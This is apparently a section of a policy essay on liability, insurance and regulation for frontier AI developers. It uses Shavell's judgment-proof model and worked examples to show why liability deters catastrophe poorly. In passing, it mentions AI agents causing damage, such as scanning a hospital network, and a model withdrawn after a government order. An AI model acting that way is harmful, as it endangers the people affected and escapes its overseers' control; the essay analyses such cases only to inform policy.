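Liability is much less effective at preventing catastrophes when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

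Wealthy companies can still be careless, though. BP was rich, yet Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) found safety shortcomings at all three major companies involved in its Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They warned that a future spill could do far more damage and that the company responsible would probably be poorer than BP.

An audit trail helps most with the third factor, the chance of a successful suit, since victims often can't trace harm to its source. But Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Courts may take a long time to set more. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most such cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so no court establishes the facts and later courts have no precedent to follow.

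Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because a court examines a company's conduct only after somebody has been hurt, whereas a regulator has to keep checking everyone (Shavell, 2012). This advantage shrinks if liability depends on an audit trail, because developers have to log millions of requests a day whether or not anything goes wrong. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI also looks small next to the losses in the example below.

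### What a developer gains from a precaution

Shavell's model leads to a simple formula. A company's yearly gain from a precaution is

d × r × min(H, A)

where d is the fall in the yearly chance of harm, r is the chance that the company is held responsible, H is the damage and A is the company's assets. The last term is whichever of H and A is smaller, since nobody can collect more than the company has.

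Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society's expected gain would be $500 million a year (0.0005 × $1 trillion), more than the precaution costs. A developer with $100 billion in assets and a 40% chance of being held responsible would gain only $20 million (0.0005 × 0.4 × $100 billion), because it can't lose more than it owns. A better audit trail that raised the chance of being held responsible to 80% would double the developer's gain to $40 million, a fifth of the precaution's cost. The table shows how the developer's gain changes with its assets.

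| Developer's assets | Gain if 40% likely to be held responsible | Gain if 80% likely | Gain if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $4 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $20 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| $400 billion | $80 million | $160 million | $200 million |
| $500 billion | $100 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| $1 trillion | $200 million | $400 million | $500 million |

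The precaution pays for itself only if the gain reaches $200 million. At 40%, the developer needs the full $1 trillion in assets to break even. The better trail lowers that requirement to $500 billion, and a perfect one would lower it to $400 billion, so the developer with $100 billion would not break even under any trail.

The audit trail is much more useful when the developer can pay for the harm. If the worst possible harm were $50 billion, the same cut in risk would be worth $25 million a year to society. The developer with $100 billion would gain $10 million a year from it with the poor trail (40%) and $20 million with the better one (80%), so it would take a $15 million precaution only with the better trail.

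These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Taking the precaution then removes the company's whole expected bill instead of half, provided a court would accept the precaution as careful enough. For the developer with $100 billion, the gain from preventing the $1 trillion disaster rises to $40 million at 40% and $80 million at 80%, still less than half the precaution's cost.

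The formula leaves out other influences on how careful a company is, such as its reputation, most people's wish not to cause a disaster, and the pressure to cut corners in a race with competitors. The value of $100 billion may also be too high, because much of an AI company's worth is in its share price, which would collapse after a catastrophe, just as the claims arrived.

### Compulsory insurance

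A developer could cover the shortfall with insurance. In the example, if the developer had an 80% chance of being held responsible, an insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $800 million a year (0.001 × 0.8 × $1 trillion). Spending $200 million on the precaution could cut the premium to $400 million, a saving of $400 million. If the chance of being held responsible were 40%, the saving would be $200 million, which only just covers the precaution's cost. Insurance and a good audit trail together can therefore make a precaution save more than it costs when neither would do so alone.

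The developer probably wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. It has only $100 billion to lose, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. A law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell's 1986 paper shows that this can backfire if the insurer can't see how careful its customer is. The premium would then be the same with or without the precaution, and the insurer would pay for any disaster, so the developer would have no financial reason to take care. This problem would be less likely if the insurer could read a reliable audit trail.

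Finding an insurer would be harder. Policies typically exclude catastrophic AI risks, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI more generally. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers it covers. The law would forbid a developer to insure itself through a subsidiary, since the money at risk would still be its own.

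Trout, whose employer insures AI but didn't fund the research, acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information. An insurer that encouraged an AI developer to hide information would make the audit trail worse.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist developed the idea of a mutual that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each member would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness, because its own money would depend on the others' conduct. Five developers with $100 billion each would have $500 billion between them, which is the break-even point in the table at 80%. But to reach it they would have to stake everything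 they owned on each other's behaviour, which they are unlikely to agree to.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. If the fee equalled the full expected harm, a precaution that halved that harm would cut the fee from, for example, $1 billion to $500 million, regardless of the developer's assets or records. The developer would pay before any disaster, so nobody would have to trace a disaster back to it. But an official would have to estimate the risk in advance, which critics of approval think officials can't do.

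Officials could at least have insurers practise pricing the most severe AI risks. Carpenter (2026) recommends this in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, pointing out that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would be rough, but they could show regulators which developers insurers consider most dangerous.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power to argue that frontier developers should have strict, exclusive and limited liability for a defined class of AI catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, because liability would be strict, or divide the blame between a developer and its customers, because it would be exclusive. Both would raise the chance of holding the developer responsible. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, and it would reduce what victims could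 recover by less than it seems, since bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. But exclusive liability would give the software company that connected the network scanner in the hospital case less reason to avoid errors that could lead to a catastrophe.

### Executives, missing records and near misses

If companies can't pay enough, the law could also punish the people who run them. Around the start of October, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Fining executives would add little, because they have less money than their companies, but a prison sentence doesn't depend on anyone's assets. An audit trail would help a prosecutor by showing who approved a release and what they had read.

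Even so, a very small chance of prison may not change executives' behavior much. In the example, the precaution would reduce an executive's yearly chance of prosecution by at most 0.04 percentage points (0.0005 × 0.8), or one in 2,500. Losing the race to release a model is a far more immediate danger to most careers. The threat of prison would be stronger if it applied to acts that prosecutors could discover without a disaster, such as lying about a test.

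Fines for missing records can also be imposed before anyone is hurt, and at a level the developer can afford. Suppose a developer saves $50 million a year by keeping poor logs, and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing. A $200 million fine would cost the developer $100 million on average, so it is better off keeping good logs. Regulators can impose much larger fines, as TD Bank's penalty for leaving most of its transactions unmonitored shows.

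After a disaster, the same $200 million fine would be far too small to deter a developer from deleting its logs. If doing so cut the developer's chance of being held responsible for a catastrophe from 80% to 40%, it would be worth $40 billion to a company with $100 billion to lose. A court could instead presume that missing records would have counted against the developer, and copies held by an outsider would make deletion less useful.

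Fines for poor record-keeping don't solve the original problem, though. Even with perfect logs, the developer gains at most $50 million from a precaution that costs $200 million, so it may skip the precaution and record that decision. The government could fine the developer for skipping the precaution, whether or not harm followed. That would work, but it would be safety regulation, and someone would have to decide beforehand which precautions were necessary.

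Near misses could help with that decision. At 0.1% a year, the disaster would happen about once in 1,000 years, which is too rare to learn from. If there were 500 near misses for each disaster, investigators would have one to study about every two years. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, the administration's AI task force said "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", Eastland reports, but the task force didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. The first 737 MAX crash showed that people can read a warning correctly and still act too late. Some dangers may also give no warning. A group making a biological weapon, for example, would try to avoid visible failures.

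The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts collect the money in advance by adding punitive damages when smaller accidents come from the same kinds of failure as an uninsurable catastrophe. In the running example, the developer can't pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion, which is an expected shortfall of $900 million a year. If a related smaller accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $18 billion per accident ($900 million ÷ 0.05) would make up the difference, and the developer could pay that amount.

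A jury, however, would have to award $18 billion for an accident that might have harmed its victims very little. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such awards may be unconstitutional, that related accidents may be hard to identify, and that developers would get only a vague signal about what to fix. The proposal uses the right incentive, but a court would have to use one accident to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened.

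### Switching a model off

A developer can also limit the damage once something has started to go wrong. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, and any developer that hosts its own model could do the same. But stopping the model doesn't undo what it has already done, because criminals can keep stolen passwords and instructions for making a pathogen.

When harm spreads by itself, people have to respond quickly. Suppose an attack starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every hour. Staff who read the log after eight hours would find 256 infected machines, and after 24 hours there would be almost 17 million. Even a perfect audit trail could come too late to prevent a disaster if people only read it the next morning. Automatic limits on the riskiest actions, such as scanning an unfamiliar network, seem more practical than automatically suspending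 suspicious accounts, because most of those accounts would belong to innocent people.

A judgment-proof developer also has too little reason to prepare for a shutdown. If a fast response would halve the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, society's expected loss would fall by $500 million a year. The developer with $100 billion would lose everything in either case, so the response would save it nothing. This is a good reason to require developers to show through regular drills that they can shut a model down quickly, instead of relying on liability to make them prepare.

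A developer that releases open weights can't switch off other people's copies and has no log of how they are used. The attacker may be anonymous, penniless or in a country that won't cooperate. The developer can argue that somebody else's modifications caused the harm. If all this reduced its chance of being held responsible to 5%, it would gain only $2.5 million from the $200 million precaution.

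One compromise is to make a developer host a model for several months before publishing the weights. Incidents during that time might reveal dangers the tests had missed, while the developer could still withdraw the model. The evidence would be incomplete, because only people who download the model can remove its safeguards, but an examiner would still learn more from a few months of real use than from tests alone.

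### When liability and regulation work better together

Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is often better than relying on either alone. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, companies can pay damages in full and victims always sue, but a company doesn't know how much care a court will demand.

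Taking more care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it makes a court more likely to find that the company was careful enough. If the company is only slightly unsure of the court's standard, a little extra care almost guarantees that it won't have to pay, so it may take too much care. If it is very unsure, the same extra care protects it less, so it may take too little. The 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology new enough to create this much uncertainty, and frontier AI is probably another.

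An invented example shows how a minimum standard can help. A company can spend $0, $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on safety. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would require nothing, a 20% chance that it would require $10 million, and a 15% chance each for $20 million and $30 million. If the company spends less than the court requires, it pays for the harm.

| Spending | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to company, no minimum | Cost to company, minimum of 10 | Cost to company, minimum of 20 |
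|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25.0 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 10 | 36 | 46 | 20.8 | 31.6 | Not allowed |
| 20 | 22 | 42 | 23.3 | 26.6 | 31.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 45 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Spending $20 million is best for society, but without a minimum the company spends $10 million, its cheapest option. If the regulator sets a minimum of $10 million, the company already meets it but now spends $20 million, because it knows that no court will require less than the legal minimum and so considers the stricter verdicts more likely. If the regulator sets the minimum at $20 million instead, the company spends $30 million, which is too much. This illustrates the paper's result that, where liability also applies, the best minimum is lower than the level of care the regulator wants.

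The result depends on how the company responds to the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the minimum rules out the more lenient verdicts and keeps the remaining ones in proportion. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later had to add a premise to complete the argument. If a company instead assumed that meeting the legal minimum would satisfy any court, it would stay at $10 million. A law that shielded developers from liability once they passed a safety test would encourage this response.

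A minimum standard also helps when care is expensive or companies expect courts to be lenient. Otherwise, it can make companies that are already careful enough waste money. For accidents that kill or seriously injure people, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both systems: no payment can fully compensate the victims.

A lower regulatory minimum makes sense only if liability is strong enough to make up the difference. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation used together, liability adds nothing once the chance of a suit or the company's assets are low enough, and the regulator should set the standard as if liability didn't exist. Kolstad and colleagues likewise suggest that policymakers may have to rely on regulation alone when a harm is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic.

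Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. A developer with $100 billion could easily pay for a break-in at one hospital, so with an 80% chance of being held responsible, it would expect to bear 80% of the cost. A regulator could keep the rules for such harms light and concentrate on the records. For the $1 trillion disaster, the same developer would expect to bear 8% of the cost, or 4% with the poorer trail. A regulator who relaxed the tests for biological weapons because victims could sue afterwards would be relying on that 8% to deter the developer.
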